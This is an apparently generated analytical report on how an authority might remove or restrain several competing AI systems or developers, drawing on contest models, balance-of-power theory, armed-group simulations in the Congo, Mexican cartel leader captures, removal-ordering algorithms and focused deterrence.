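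When rivals are unequal, excluding the one that values the prize most can raise total effort. Suppose the prize is worth 4 to A and 1 to each of B and C. Neither B nor C would ever exert more than 1, so A has no need to either, and it picks an effort at random between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. Suppose C stays out. B also stays out three times in four and otherwise picks at random between 0 and 1, so its effort averages 0.125 overall. The expected total is 0.625, by the formula in Gale and Stegeman's *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (1994). (It is slightly lower, about 0.61, if B and C both take part.) If an organiser excludes A, B and C compete as equals and the expected total rises to 1.

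Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) found this exclusion principle in lobbying, in *Rigging the lobbying process*. A politician who cannot openly sell a favour can still collect contributions from everyone who hopes for it, and keep the losers' money too. The politician may collect more by shutting out the lobbyist who wants the favour most, because a much stronger competitor discourages the others from contributing. An authority trying to reduce dangerous effort has the opposite aim, and here it would do better to leave all three alone than to remove the strongest.

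Fang (2002) showed in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* that the exclusion principle fails in the lottery contest. With values of 4, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, A exerts effort of 0.691 and B and C exert 0.099 each, for a total of 0.889. Without A, B and C each exert about two and a half times as much effort, 0.25, but the total falls to 0.5. B and C were already competing against A, so removing A releases less suppressed effort, and A had supplied most of the total.

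In a lottery contest, removing an active rival always lowers total effort. When effort costs 1 per unit, each active rival's share of the total is 1 minus the ratio of total effort to the value that rival places on the prize. If the total rose or stayed the same, no survivor's share could grow. But the survivors' combined share must grow, because it was less than 1 before the removal and must equal 1 afterwards. The same reasoning shows that removing the strongest rival lowers the total most.

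The all-pay auction has a different best target. Only the two strongest remaining rivals matter there, and if they value the prize at *v* and a smaller *w*, expected total effort is *w*(*v* + *w*)/(2*v*). The following table applies both models to three rivals who are much closer together, with values of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0:

| Who goes | Total effort, lottery contest | Expected total effort, all-pay auction |
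|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.729 | 1.054 |
| The strongest | 0.524 | 0.955 |
| The second strongest | 0.545 | 0.917 |
| The weakest | 0.574 | 1.054 |

In the all-pay auction, removing the second strongest of three unequal rivals always lowers total effort most. The leader's effort depends on its closest challenger, and without that challenger it only has to beat the weakest rival. Removing the leader would leave two more evenly matched rivals, who would compete harder. But removing the second strongest also gives the strongest a better chance of winning, so total effort is the wrong thing to minimise if the main danger lies in what the winner does with the prize.

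Whether exclusion backfires also depends on how close the rivals' values are. With values of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, excluding the leader lowers the all-pay total a little. If the two followers are exactly equal, excluding any leader raises the total, but only slightly when the lead is small. With values of 1.1, 1 and 1, the total rises from 0.955 to 1. The large increase with values of 4, 1 and 1 requires a dominant leader, which a group of comparably dangerous systems doesn't have.

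### Caps, handicaps and tilted rules

Milder restraints can also backfire in an all-pay auction. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale found in 1998 that limiting everyone's spending may increase the total. For example, two rivals who value the prize at 4 and 1 have an expected total spend of 0.625. If neither may spend more than 0.4, the weaker one can match the stronger and win half the time, which is worth 0.5 to it, so it spends the full 0.4. The stronger does the same, and the total rises to 0.8. In this example, only a cap below about 0.31 would reduce total spending. Fang proved that a cap cannot raise total spending in a lottery contest.

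Raising the leader's costs makes the contest more even in the same way. With values of 4, 1 and 1, doubling A's cost per unit of effort raises the expected total effort from 0.625 to 0.75. Quadrupling it makes all three equal and raises the total to 1. A puts in no more effort than before, so the increase comes from rivals who now think they can win.

Gale and Stegeman object to the exclusion principle from the politician's point of view, not the public's. They argue that it holds only if the highest bidder must win. If the strongest bidder wins only by beating every other bid by a set margin, the politician should never exclude that bidder. With values of 4 and 1 and a margin just under 3, A adds the margin to what it would otherwise have bid, and the expected total of the bids is close to 3.625, compared with 1 under exclusion. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* likewise finds that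 the exclusion principle becomes obsolete once an organiser can favour particular contestants.

An authority that wants a leader to put in less effort can end up with more, depending on how it restrains the leader. Suppose a regulator requires the most capable developer to prove that its product is far better than its competitors' products before a government agency may buy it. A developer that values the contract highly enough would respond to this handicap by working much harder. Raising the cost of effort, by contrast, can make the leader work less.

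A strong rival can discourage others only if they know it is strong. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) studies contestants who know their own ability but not their opponents'. When the organiser admits only the strongest, each infers from its own admission that the others are strong too. Having fewer opponents should make a contestant work less, and believing them to be stronger might make it work more, but on balance nobody works harder than in a contest open to all. Total effort is therefore highest when everyone is admitted. Under these conditions, if an authority removed the weakest rivals and made this clear, the rest would reduce their effort, whereas the all-pay auction with known values predicts no change.

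### Majorities and the balance of power

Removing one actor can be dangerous even if it lowers total effort. When three actors can fight or seize one another's resources, each may be safe because any two together could stop the third. But if one actor holds more than half of all resources, the others could not stop it even together. Scholars of international relations call the avoidance of such dominance the balance of power.

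Wagner's *The theory of games and the balance of power* (1986) and Niou, Rose and Ordeshook's *Balance of Power* turned the old idea of a balance of power into formal games. In these models a system is stable if every participant survives, and both works look for divisions of resources that make it stable. Niou and his co-authors later added growing resources, the cost of war, preventive attacks and geography. Van Belle's *Balance of Power and System Stability* (1998) used a seven-player simulation over the internet to examine such predictions about stability.

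Suppose three actors hold 45, 30 and 25 units. Nobody has a majority, and any two outweigh the third. If two of them attack the third together, each has a reason to stop before the victim is gone, since the larger of the two would then hold a majority and could turn on its ally. An outside authority that removes an actor ignores this reason for restraint, and whichever it removes, one of the other two ends up with more than half:

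| Who goes | Shares of those who remain |
|---|---|
| The actor with 45 | 55% and 45% |
| The actor with 30 | 64% and 36% |
| The actor with 25 | 60% and 40% |

Removing the largest of three rivals sometimes leaves the closest balance between the other two, but not always. Suppose the three hold 34, 33 and 10 units of resources. The smallest has only 13% of the total, yet neither of the others can dominate as long as it could join the other side. Removing either of the larger two leaves one survivor with about 77% of the remaining resources, while removing the smallest leaves a split of 51% to 49%. The best target is the rival whose removal leaves the other two most evenly matched, which may be the largest or the smallest.

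When only two actors remain, one has a majority unless they are exactly equal. If there are four to begin with, removing one may leave no one with a majority. For example, if they hold 30, 28, 22 and 20, no survivor has more than 42% after any single removal. But if they hold 40, 30, 20 and 10, removing the actor with 30 leaves the strongest with 57% of the remaining total, while no other removal gives anyone more than half. As in the all-pay auction, removing the second strongest actor helps the leader most.

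The percentages apply only if the removed actor's resources disappear. If the authority removes the actor with 45 units and those resources pass to the one with 30, the survivor has 75 units against 25. The argument also depends on actors being able to combine their strength and defeat one another, which suits states and armed groups better than companies, because a firm with 55% of a market cannot eliminate the firms that hold the rest. Even among states, the weaker ones may not join forces. Robert Powell found no general tendency to balance in his 1999 model of three states.

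In a lottery contest, an actor that makes more than half of the total effort reduces its effort when its rivals reduce theirs. Removing one rival may therefore leave a survivor that makes less effort but that nobody could stop if it decided to make more.

### How the survivors gain, and why they sometimes relax

In the models, removing one rival can make the others more dangerous in several ways. One is released pressure, which is behind the exclusion principle. A strong rival can make effort look pointless to the others, and once it is gone, they try harder. In the all-pay auction with values of 4, 1 and 1, the average combined effort of B and C rises eightfold when A is removed, from 0.125 to 1, although their abilities have not changed. An assessment of B and C made while A was active would therefore have missed most of the danger, however careful it was.

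The survivors may also inherit the removed actor's resources. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied how territory that a state gains today can increase its military strength tomorrow. Customers, staff and computing power could have the same effect among AI developers, if extra revenue makes the next model cheaper to build. In the lottery contest with three equal rivals, removing one lowers total effort from 0.667 to 0.5 if the two survivors' costs stay the same. If inherited resources lower their costs by 10%, total effort falls only to 0.556. With a 25% saving it stays at 0.667, so the authority gains nothing, and any larger saving leaves more effort than before.

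Removing a leading rival can also bring in rivals that had not been competing. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) restates the condition for this in the lottery contest. A rival stays out if it values the prize at less than the total effort of the active rivals. Suppose A and B value the prize at 4, and C and D value it at 1. A and B each exert an effort of 1, so the total is 2 and C and D stay out. When the authority removes A, B cuts its effort to 0.691, and C and D enter with 0.099 each. The removal reduces total effort to 0.889, but the authority now faces three active rivals instead of two, and it may not have considered restraining C or D.

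B's reaction in that example shows the opposite effect, because B has less need to hurry once its only serious challenger is gone. This complement case is strongest when two rivals are far ahead of everybody else, but removing a weak rival can also produce it. If A values the prize at 4, B and C each value it at 1, and the authority removes C, A cuts its effort from 0.691 to 0.64, although B raises its effort from 0.099 to 0.16. In models of AI races, a developer with less need to hurry may also have more time for safety work.

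Several of these routes can operate at once, making some of the remaining rivals more dangerous and others less. An authority can find out in advance how many rivals are close to the front, whether any of them has more than half of the effort, whether coming second is worth anything, and how easily customers or staff can move. The size of the rivals' responses is much harder to predict. Wars between several armed groups are one of the few settings where researchers have measured such responses after the fact.

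## What happened when one of several armed groups was removed?

The key player in a group is the actor whose removal most reduces total harmful activity once the others have responded. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) introduced the idea in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* for networks in which people do more of something when their associates do more, as members of a criminal network might. Removing one person from such a network ends that person's activity and also reduces the activity of their associates and their associates' own associates.

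In the simplest version of the model, a player's activity is 1, its level when alone, plus a fixed fraction *a* of the activity of everyone it is linked to. Ballester and colleagues give an example with 11 players. Ten form two groups of five, with every member of a group linked to the others, and the eleventh, the bridge, is linked to two members of each group. If *a* is 0.2, the bridge's activity is 8.3, the four players linked to it have 9.2 each, and the other six have 7.8 each, for a total of 91.7. Removing one of the four most active players lowers the total to 51.3. Removing the bridge lowers it to 50.0 because the two groups are no longer connected. The bridge is therefore the key player, the one whose removal lowers total activity most, although four others are more active. If *a* is 0.1, links matter less, and the key player is one of those four.

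The best pair to remove may not include the key player. With *a* at 0.2, removing the bridge and then the best remaining target brings the total to 35.0, while removing one of the bridge's contacts from each group brings it to 24.4.

In this model, removing a player never raises total activity, even if all players also compete with one another, because a link between two players can only make them more active. Armed groups have enemies as well as associates, and removing one group can make the others more or less active.

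### Eighty groups in the Congo

*Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) fits a model of alliances and enmities to the Second Congo War and its aftermath. The war began in 1998, after Rwanda and Uganda fell out with Laurent-Désiré Kabila, the Congolese president they had helped bring to power. It officially ended in 2003, but the fighting went on. The data cover 4,676 violent events from 1998 to 2010 and 80 armed groups, including national armies, rebel movements and local militias. König and colleagues worked out who was allied with whom from expert accounts and, for smaller groups, from who had fought beside or against whom. On average, a group had about three enemies and 2.4 allies. A group's allies were often not allied with each other, so the groups did not form two camps.

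The model is a version of the lottery contest in which groups compete for territory and natural resources. A group's strength is its own fighting effort, plus a fraction of its allies' effort, minus a fraction of its enemies' effort. Each group spends resources only on its own fighting, so it can fight less when its allies fight more, but it has to fight more when its enemies do. Allies' efforts are therefore strategic substitutes, and enemies' efforts are strategic complements.

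Measuring these responses is difficult because every group reacts to groups that are reacting to it, and a shock such as a political crisis can make several neighbouring groups fight more at once. König and colleagues used rainfall to get around this problem. Farm work pays better in wet years, so armed groups find fewer recruits, and muddy roads hinder them further. Rain on an enemy's territory therefore reduces the enemy's fighting for reasons unrelated to the group being studied. If one also accounts for rain on that group's own territory, any change that follows in its fighting is its response to the enemy.

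By this method, 100 extra clashes involving a group's enemies lead the group into about 8 more clashes, and 100 extra involving its allies lead it into about 11 fewer. Clashes involving neutral groups have no measurable effect, as the model predicts. A simple comparison without the rainfall step shows almost no response to allies' clashes.

The directions of the two effects are better supported than their sizes. The directions held in most of the alternative analyses König and colleagues tried, though satellite rainfall data gave weaker and sometimes statistically insignificant results. The main analysis treats the Congolese army under Laurent Kabila and under his son Joseph as two separate groups, and treating it as one roughly halves both effects.

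### Removing one group at a time, in simulation

König and colleagues simulated the removal of armed groups rather than observing it. They used their estimates to calculate how much each group would fight in an average year, then deleted one group and calculated the new equilibrium. They excluded the Congolese army and police as targets because removing a country's own government forces was not a realistic policy.

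The table gives the resulting fall in total fighting for eight of the groups. The RCD-Goma was a rebel faction backed by Rwanda, and the RCD-Kisangani was one backed by Uganda. The FDLR was a Rwandan Hutu force, the LRA is the Lord's Resistance Army, and the UPC and the Lendu militia fought in the north-eastern province of Ituri. The first figure in each range is the fall if both responses are one standard deviation weaker, and the second is the fall if both are one standard deviation stronger.

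| Group removed | Enemies, allies | Share of fighting | Fall in total fighting | Weaker / stronger responses | Fall once alliances change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCD-Goma | 14, 4 | 8.7% | 15.1% | 12.5% / 18.1% | 13.7% |
| RCD-Kisangani | 13, 5 | 6.0% | 9.4% | 7.0% / 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Rwanda | 17, 9 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 5.3% / 10.9% | 10.5% |
| LRA | 6, 1 | 4.1% | 5.6% | 3.8% / 11.5% | 5.1% |
| FDLR | 5, 6 | 6.6% | 5.5% | 5.9% / 4.4% | 5.8% |
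| Mayi-Mayi militias | 6, 7 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.4% / 2.2% | 8.3% |
| UPC | 5, 1 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 1.8% / 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Lendu militia | 6, 3 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 3.9% / −1.2% | 4.7% |

In the full simulation, removing the RCD-Goma, which did about 8.7% of the fighting, cuts the total by 15%. Once the group is gone, each of its 14 enemies cuts its own fighting by about 8.3% of what the RCD-Goma used to do, and each of its 4 allies adds about 11.4%. Together, these responses reduce fighting by a further 71% or so of the RCD-Goma's own amount. The total should therefore fall by about 1.7 times 8.7%, or 14.8%, which is close to the simulated result.

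The same calculation explains why removing the LRA reduces total fighting slightly more than removing the FDLR, even though the FDLR fought 50% more. The LRA had six enemies, who would fight less without it, and only one ally, who would fight more. The FDLR had more allies than enemies. As a rough rule, removing a group cuts total fighting by more than the group's own share if the group has more than about 1.4 enemies for every ally.

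But the LRA's advantage is small and depends on the estimates. If the responses are one standard deviation weaker, removing the FDLR or the Mayi-Mayi militias does more good than removing the LRA. If they are one standard deviation stronger, removing the Lendu militia raises total fighting by 1.2%. König and colleagues say their results "must be taken with a grain of salt".

The surviving groups might also change sides. To allow for this, König and colleagues estimated what makes two groups allies, enemies or neither, using factors such as distance, ethnicity and shared enemies. They then simulated each removal 1,000 times, letting the links change, and took the median result. The last column of the table shows these effects, taken from König, Rohner and colleagues' *Supplement to "Networks in Conflict"* (2017). When links can change, removing Rwanda cuts fighting by 10.5% instead of 6.6%,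 because three enmities among the other groups end and four alliances form. The benefit of removing the UPC falls by two-thirds.

The RCD-Goma is the best single group to remove in every column, and it was also the most active of the groups that König and colleagues considered removing. Ranking the groups by their own share of the fighting would therefore have picked the right one to remove first. The ranking would have been less reliable further down, since it puts the FDLR above Rwanda, RCD-Kisangani and the Mayi-Mayi militias.

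Removing allies together reduces fighting by more than the sum of their separate effects. Rwanda and the RCD-Goma did 14% of the fighting between them, and removing both cuts the total by 24%, about 12% more than that sum, because an ally that would have fought harder after its partner's removal is gone too. Adding the CNDP, another ally of Rwanda, brings the cut to 29.5%. Removing a large part of the network can bring diminishing returns, though. The 16 groups with more than five enemies did 80% of the fighting, but removing them all cuts it by only 68%, because the remaining groups fight more.

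### Embargoes and truces

König and colleagues also simulated an arms embargo, which leaves the target in the war but makes fighting more expensive for it. They multiplied one group's cost of fighting by ten. The target typically fought 40 to 60% less, but total fighting fell by at most about 3%, when the target was the RCD-Goma, and it rose for some targets. The other groups typically fought more, as a handicapped contestant's rivals do.

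When an embargo raised costs only slightly, it was best to target six groups. The best number fell as the rise in costs grew, and once costs were at least 17 times their normal level, it was best to target only one. In an example with a still heavier embargo, König and colleagues extended it from the RCD-Goma to the CNDP. The CNDP fought about a quarter less, but the other groups fought more and the RCD-Goma recovered some of its activity, so there was more fighting overall than when the RCD-Goma was the only target.

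Ending hostility between groups would have a much larger effect. If every pair of enemies became neutral, total fighting would fall by 65%. That is hardly realistic, but a single truce would also affect fighting well beyond the two sides. Clashes between the Congolese army and Rwanda made up only 1% of the fighting, yet a truce between them would cut the total by 6.3%, nearly as much as removing Rwanda. Neither army would need to match the other's effort, and their other enemies would have less to respond to. In Ituri, reconciling the groups with one another and with the Congolese army would cut total fighting by 10%, while removing the local groups would cut it by 9%.

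These figures count clashes regardless of how many people died, and they leave out attacks on civilians in which the group met no armed opponent. A group that mainly attacked villagers would look less harmful than it was. The simulations also assume that a removed group disappears completely and that no successor takes over its fighters or territory. In practice, governments more often remove a group's leader than the whole group.

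### Captured cartel leaders in Mexico

In December 2006 Mexico's new president sent the army against the country's drug cartels. A central aim was to capture or kill their leaders. By January 2011 the security forces had caught or killed 20 of the 37 men on the government's most-wanted list. The national homicide rate dropped at first, then began to climb in January 2008, and by the end of 2010 it was 150% above its level before the campaign.

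Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, studied how much of the rise resulted from the captures. They used the first capture of a leader or regional lieutenant from each of the five cartels or cartel alliances that existed when the campaign began. These captures took place between August 2007 and December 2008. They mapped where each cartel had operated before the campaign, and compared changes in monthly homicides from 2001 to 2010 between places connected with a capture and places elsewhere. This comparison removes the effects of national trends and of lasting differences between places. They used only first captures because one capture can lead to the next, so their estimates include the effects of any later ones.

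Homicides rose by 60 to 80% in the municipality where the capture took place and stayed high for at least a year. Violence also rose in other places where the captured man's cartel operated. In neighboring places, homicides were 28% higher in the first six months and 17% higher in the next six, though both estimates are imprecise. In more distant ones, the increase was 7% at first and 18% after a year. Lindo and Padilla-Romo attributed about 11,600 homicides between 2007 and 2010 to these captures, or 17% of the total.

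In neighbouring municipalities where the cartel did not operate, the 2015 version found that homicides fell instead, though most of the decreases were not statistically significant. The published version, Lindo and Padilla-Romo's *Kingpin approaches to fighting crime and community violence* (2018), reports reductions in the municipalities surrounding the place of capture. Violence may have moved elsewhere. Anyone who looked only at these areas would conclude that the captures had worked.

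Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, studied the killing as well as the capture of cartel leaders and lieutenants. They compared each affected municipality with a combination of other municipalities that had matched its homicide trend before the event, and measured how far the two diverged afterwards. Violence between cartels rose mainly in the first six months after the loss of a leader, while homicides among the general population stayed higher for longer. The loss of a lieutenant raised violence only in municipalities on the transport network, such as those with a port or a fast road to the US border. Violence also spread to neighbouring municipalities, particularly ones on that network. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lindo and Padilla-Romo noted that they and Calderón's team had worked independently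 and reached similar conclusions by different methods.

Both teams faced a selection problem, because governments don't choose whom to capture at random. A cartel that is already splitting may be easier for police to penetrate, and may be about to become more violent whether or not they catch its leader. Poiré and Martínez, who disputed criticism of the government, argued in 2011 that the government tended to intervene where cartels were already fighting over territory.

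Several checks count against this explanation. Lindo and Padilla-Romo found no unusual rise in homicides before the captures. The later rise was concentrated among men aged 15 to 59, the people most likely to work in the drug trade, while domestic violence and infant mortality did not change. Leaving out any one cartel changed the estimates but not the conclusion. But there were only five first captures, and these checks would not detect a split that led to both a capture and a wave of killings in the same month.

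The economist Melissa Dell compared municipalities where the president's party narrowly won the mayor's office with those where it narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such close elections, and mayors from the president's party were likely to make federal operations easier. Violence was higher where the party won, which also suggests that crackdowns increased it, although Calderón and colleagues point out that Dell had no direct measure of what the government did.

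### Removing a leader and removing an organisation

When soldiers captured a cartel's leader, the cartel kept its gunmen, smuggling routes and income. Calderón and colleagues describe four ways a capture could increase violence. Deputies may fight over the succession, and rivals may attack while the cartel is weak. Local gangs that the leader had kept under control may turn to kidnapping and extortion. The cartel may also attack the state, to show its strength or to get the government to blame a rival.

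Removing a whole cartel would not cause a succession fight, because there would be no organisation left to inherit, though rivals could still fight over its routes. The Mexican results therefore don't show that removing an entire organisation raises violence, and they don't contradict the Congo simulations, in which removing a whole group usually reduced it. Capturing a leader is more like imposing an embargo, because it weakens a group that stays in the fight, and the simulated embargoes also sometimes increased violence.

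Capturing a leader can also increase the number of actors. After the police arrested Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, the head of the Guadalajara cartel, in 1989, the men who ran its territories founded the Sinaloa, Tijuana, Juárez and Gulf cartels, which the government was fighting two decades later.

Bryan Price found that terrorist groups that lost their leader were more likely to end. He argues that removing a leader works when a group depends on its leader and can't easily find another, and that both are true of terrorist groups. Patrick Johnston compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones, which reduces selection bias because the government had chosen a target in both cases. Insurgencies were more likely to end after a successful attempt, and insurgent attacks fell. But Jenna Jordan found that removing a leader often prolonged the life of groups that would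 otherwise have broken up, so the evidence on political violence is mixed.

The political scientist Brian Phillips argued in 2015 that criminal organisations should respond differently from terrorist groups to the loss of a leader. People join a cartel mainly for money, and the demand for drugs continues after a leader is gone, so someone will want to take over. A terrorist group depends more on a cause and on a person who can hold its members to it. If Phillips is right, one can guess the effect of a removal partly from what the organisation was competing for and whether it is still available.

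### What applies to AI

When an AI developer stops, its customers still want the service, and rivals can compete for them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, for example, customers rushed to rival models. In this respect an AI company is more like a cartel than a terrorist group. Switching off a model also resembles capturing a leader more than removing an organisation, because the company keeps its staff, computers and customers. But one cause of violence in Mexico, deputies fighting to replace a captured leader, has no counterpart in an AI company, because its managers decide which model comes next.

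The contrast between enemies and allies is also useful. Some of a developer's competitors may be working faster mainly to keep up with it, and they might slow down if it stopped, like the enemies of the RCD-Goma. Others may be ready to take over its work, like the allies of the FDLR. Before ranking possible targets, an authority could ask which kind of competitor is more common for each one. The weights of 8 and 11 per 100 are not evidence about AI companies, and König and colleagues warn against applying their results mechanically even to other wars.

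A developer can also be a key player without being the most dangerous one. If many other companies build products on a model it releases openly, stopping its next release would slow all of them. But unlike a cartel leader, a model can be copied, so an authority can't remove it once people have downloaded it.

The largest difference between these armed groups and AI developers is how they cause harm. In the Congo and Mexico, much of the harm came from fighting between rivals, so anything that made them compete less also made people safer. AI developers compete by building and selling products, and the harm they do also depends on how carefully they build them. Two companies could both compete less and still release more dangerous models. Calderón and colleagues trace the cartels' wars partly to the lack of anyone who could enforce agreements between them. AI companies have courts to enforce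 their contracts, and their customers can leave peacefully, so a violent struggle for a vacated market is unlikely, but competitors are no less likely to expand into it.

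## In what order should an authority restrain several systems?

Most of the Congo simulations deleted only one armed group. An authority that intends to restrain several systems but can handle only one at a time has to plan an order. All the systems are running at first, and each restraint leaves a smaller set running, with its own level of risk. The authority wants the order with the least total harm, which may not begin with the restraint that lowers risk most.

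Suppose A, B and C together pose a risk of 28 a month. The authority can remove one now, one in a month and one in two months. With two systems active, the monthly risk is 20 for B and C, 22 for A and C, and 24 for A and B. Alone, A poses a monthly risk of 8, B 14 and C 15.

The best order is B, C, A. Removing B first leaves a risk of 22 in the first month, and removing C next leaves only 8 from A in the second, for a total of 30. Removing A first leaves the lowest risk in the first month, 20, but B or C must then run alone in the second, so the total is at least 34. A adds between 7 and 10 to the monthly risk whichever other systems are running. But when either B or C is removed, the other still causes much of the same risk. C adds only 4 when A and B are both active, but 14 when only A is.

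### Working backwards

With three systems, it is easy to add up all six orders. For larger numbers, it is quicker to start at the end. When one system is left, the authority bears that system's risk for a month and then removes it. For each pair, it adds the pair's monthly risk to the cheaper of the two single-system months that can follow:

| Active systems | Risk this month | Remove next | Least total from here |
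|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | A | 8 |
| B | 14 | B | 14 |
| C | 15 | C | 15 |
| A and B | 24 | B | 24 + 8 = 32 |
| A and C | 22 | C | 22 + 8 = 30 |
| B and C | 20 | C | 20 + 14 = 34 |

The pair with the lowest total is A and C, so B goes first. The table then gives the rest of the path.

An authority can restrain five systems in 120 different orders, but those systems form only 32 subsets, counting the full set and the empty one. Ten systems have more than 3.6 million orders and 1,024 subsets. The authority can avoid repeating work by finding the best way to finish once for each subset of remaining systems. For example, all six orders of restraining A, B and C leave D and E, and the best way to finish from there is the same in each case.

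A laptop could do this for twenty systems. Estimating the risks is much harder, because an authority facing five active systems has seen only one of the 32 subsets in operation. It could estimate each system's risk alone and how the two systems in each pair affect each other's risk, which takes 15 numbers, and assume that larger combinations add no further effects. The method also assumes that risk depends only on which systems are active, not on earlier events. If B is more dangerous after hiring A's staff than after C hired them, the two cases need separate rows.

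As with two systems, the best order depends on the waits between removals. If the second removal comes *v* months after the first, and the third *w* months after the second, the loss is 20*v* + 14*w* when the authority starts with A and 22*v* + 8*w* when it starts with B. The authority should start with A only if *v* is more than three times *w*, which might happen if it expected a long court case over its second target and none over its third.

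### When the best next step is good enough

An authority without risk estimates for every subset of systems might remove, at each step, whichever system lowers risk most. Computer scientists call this a greedy choice. *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) proves a guarantee for this method if no removal raises total risk and returns diminish, meaning that removing a given system lowers risk by less the more systems have already gone. An authority that can make *K* removals then achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*K* of the largest possible reduction in risk. That is 75% for two removals, 70% for three, and never less than 63%.

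The proof compares the greedy choice with the best possible set of *K* removals. If returns diminish, the separate reductions from the removals in that set add up to at least their joint reduction, so at any stage one of them must close at least 1/*K* of the remaining gap to the best result. The greedy choice closes at least as much, so after *K* steps at most (1 − 1/*K*)^*K* of the original gap is left.

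For example, suppose there are 12 kinds of harm, each worth 1 a month, and that each stops if any system involved in it stops. Y is involved in six, Z in the other six, and X in three of Y's and four of Z's. The greedy authority removes X first, which ends seven harms, and then Y, which ends three more. Removing Y and Z would have ended all 12, so the greedy authority achieves 83% of the best result. It could do better by working out the greedy choices that would follow each possible first target, then picking the best of these plans. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) shows that this raises the guarantee for three removals from 70% to 83%, and that no method needing a similar amount of calculation can guarantee more.

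These percentages describe the risk left at the end and ignore the harm done along the way. *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter, 2020) proves a looser guarantee for total harm, which also covers restraints that take different amounts of time to impose. If returns diminish, always choosing the restraint that lowers risk most per month of work keeps total harm within four times the minimum. Suppose X poses a risk of 12 and takes six months to remove, while Y poses 4 and takes one month. Y comes first, because removing it lowers risk by 4 per month of work and removing X lowers it by only 2. Adding up the risk in each month then gives a total harm of 88, compared with 100 if the authority starts with X.

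Returns diminish when active systems make each other more dangerous, because the first removal eliminates both a system's own risk and the risk it added to the others. Returns increase when systems can substitute for each other. The first removal then achieves little because the others take over, the last achieves a lot, and the guarantee fails. Suppose B and C together cause 20 units of harm a month whether one or both are active, while A causes 1. An authority with two removals should remove B and C. A greedy authority removes A first, because removing B or C alone would change nothing, and its second removal achieves nothing. It gets 5% of the possible reduction, and would get even less if A were less harmful.

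This is the case to worry about with rival AI systems, because a surviving system that takes over the removed system's users acts as its substitute. In the two-system example at the start of the report, removing B lowered the total by 9, and removing A afterwards lowered it by 13. The joint removals of allied groups in the Congo simulations followed the same pattern.

*Tight Algorithm and Hardness for Submodular Linear Ordering* (Abboud and Schwartz, 2026) shows that if returns increase and a removal may also raise total risk, no method that checks a manageable number of subsets can always stay within a fixed multiple of the least harm. The possible shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of systems. If no removal raises total risk, a known method that builds the order from the last removal back to the first stays within twice the least harm. With five systems, the authority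 can find the least harmful order by working backwards through the 32 subsets.

The authority can also check how far its case is from diminishing returns. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) uses a measure called the submodularity ratio, which compares the sum of the separate reductions in risk with the joint reduction. In the three-system example, removing B from the full set lowers risk by 6 and removing C lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by 20, so the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. The usual guarantee holds in full at a ratio of 1, weakens as the ratio falls, and disappears at zero, which is the ratio for perfect stand-ins.

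### Concentrating a threat

An authority can sometimes threaten a penalty instead of removing a system, and let each actor decide whether to comply. A threat that works uses up none of the authority's capacity to punish. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) studies an enforcer who can punish only a few violators. The more people break the rule, the less likely each one is to be punished, so widespread violation and widespread compliance can both sustain themselves.

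Kleiman (2009) gives an example with two people, Al and Bob, in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one violation per round. Al decides first. If he breaks the rule, Bob can obey for $10 or break it too and face an even chance of the $15 penalty, an average cost of $7.50, so Bob breaks it. Al foresees this and also expects to pay $7.50 on average, so both break the rule and the enforcer punishes one of them.

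Now suppose the enforcer announces that if both violate, Al will take the penalty. Al obeys, because $10 is less than $15. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he obeys too. The enforcer prevents both violations without imposing a penalty or adding capacity. The same reasoning extends to any number of people, because nobody wants to be the first violator.

Kleiman and Kilmer's dynamic concentration applies this in stages. The enforcer focuses on a few actors until they comply, then uses the freed capacity on the next few. A parking example in Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails* (2005) shows how much enforcement capacity this can save. Legal parking costs $10 a day, the fine for illegal parking is $30, and one attendant can write 100 tickets a day for 1,000 drivers, all of whom park illegally. If the tickets are spread evenly, each driver pays an average of $3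 a day in fines, so nobody changes. Deterring all 1,000 at once would take more than 333 tickets a day. But if the attendant announces that 200 particular drivers will be ticketed first, each of them faces at least a 50% chance of a fine, an expected cost of at least $15, and parks legally. The attendant can then add the next 200, keeping the first group at the top of the list in case anyone relapses.

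For AI developers, obeying might mean passing a security audit, and the enforcer might have a team that can take only one company to court at a time. The threat fails if the team misses too many violations. In the example of Al and Bob, the order works only if the enforcer catches more than two-thirds of violations, because below that Al's expected penalty is less than $10. Erev and colleagues (2010) found the same sensitivity to missed violations in simulations of people who learn from experience instead of calculating.

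The actors also have to know about the threat. *When Brute Force Fails* recommends telling high-risk people and groups directly, and the systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* describes direct, explicit warnings as a key part of police programmes built on this idea. Kleiman's 2005 report warns that enforcers may give up too soon, because violators take time to notice a stricter policy, and until they do it means more punishment.

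The best test comes from tax collection. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, worked with a district of Lima that could seize money from about 400 bank accounts a month. Of 13,432 people with overdue property taxes and charges, half went through the usual process, in which most received formal warnings at about the same time. The researchers ranked the rest and gave the top 400 a firm deadline, on average six weeks away. Each week, as people paid, the researchers moved others into the top 400.

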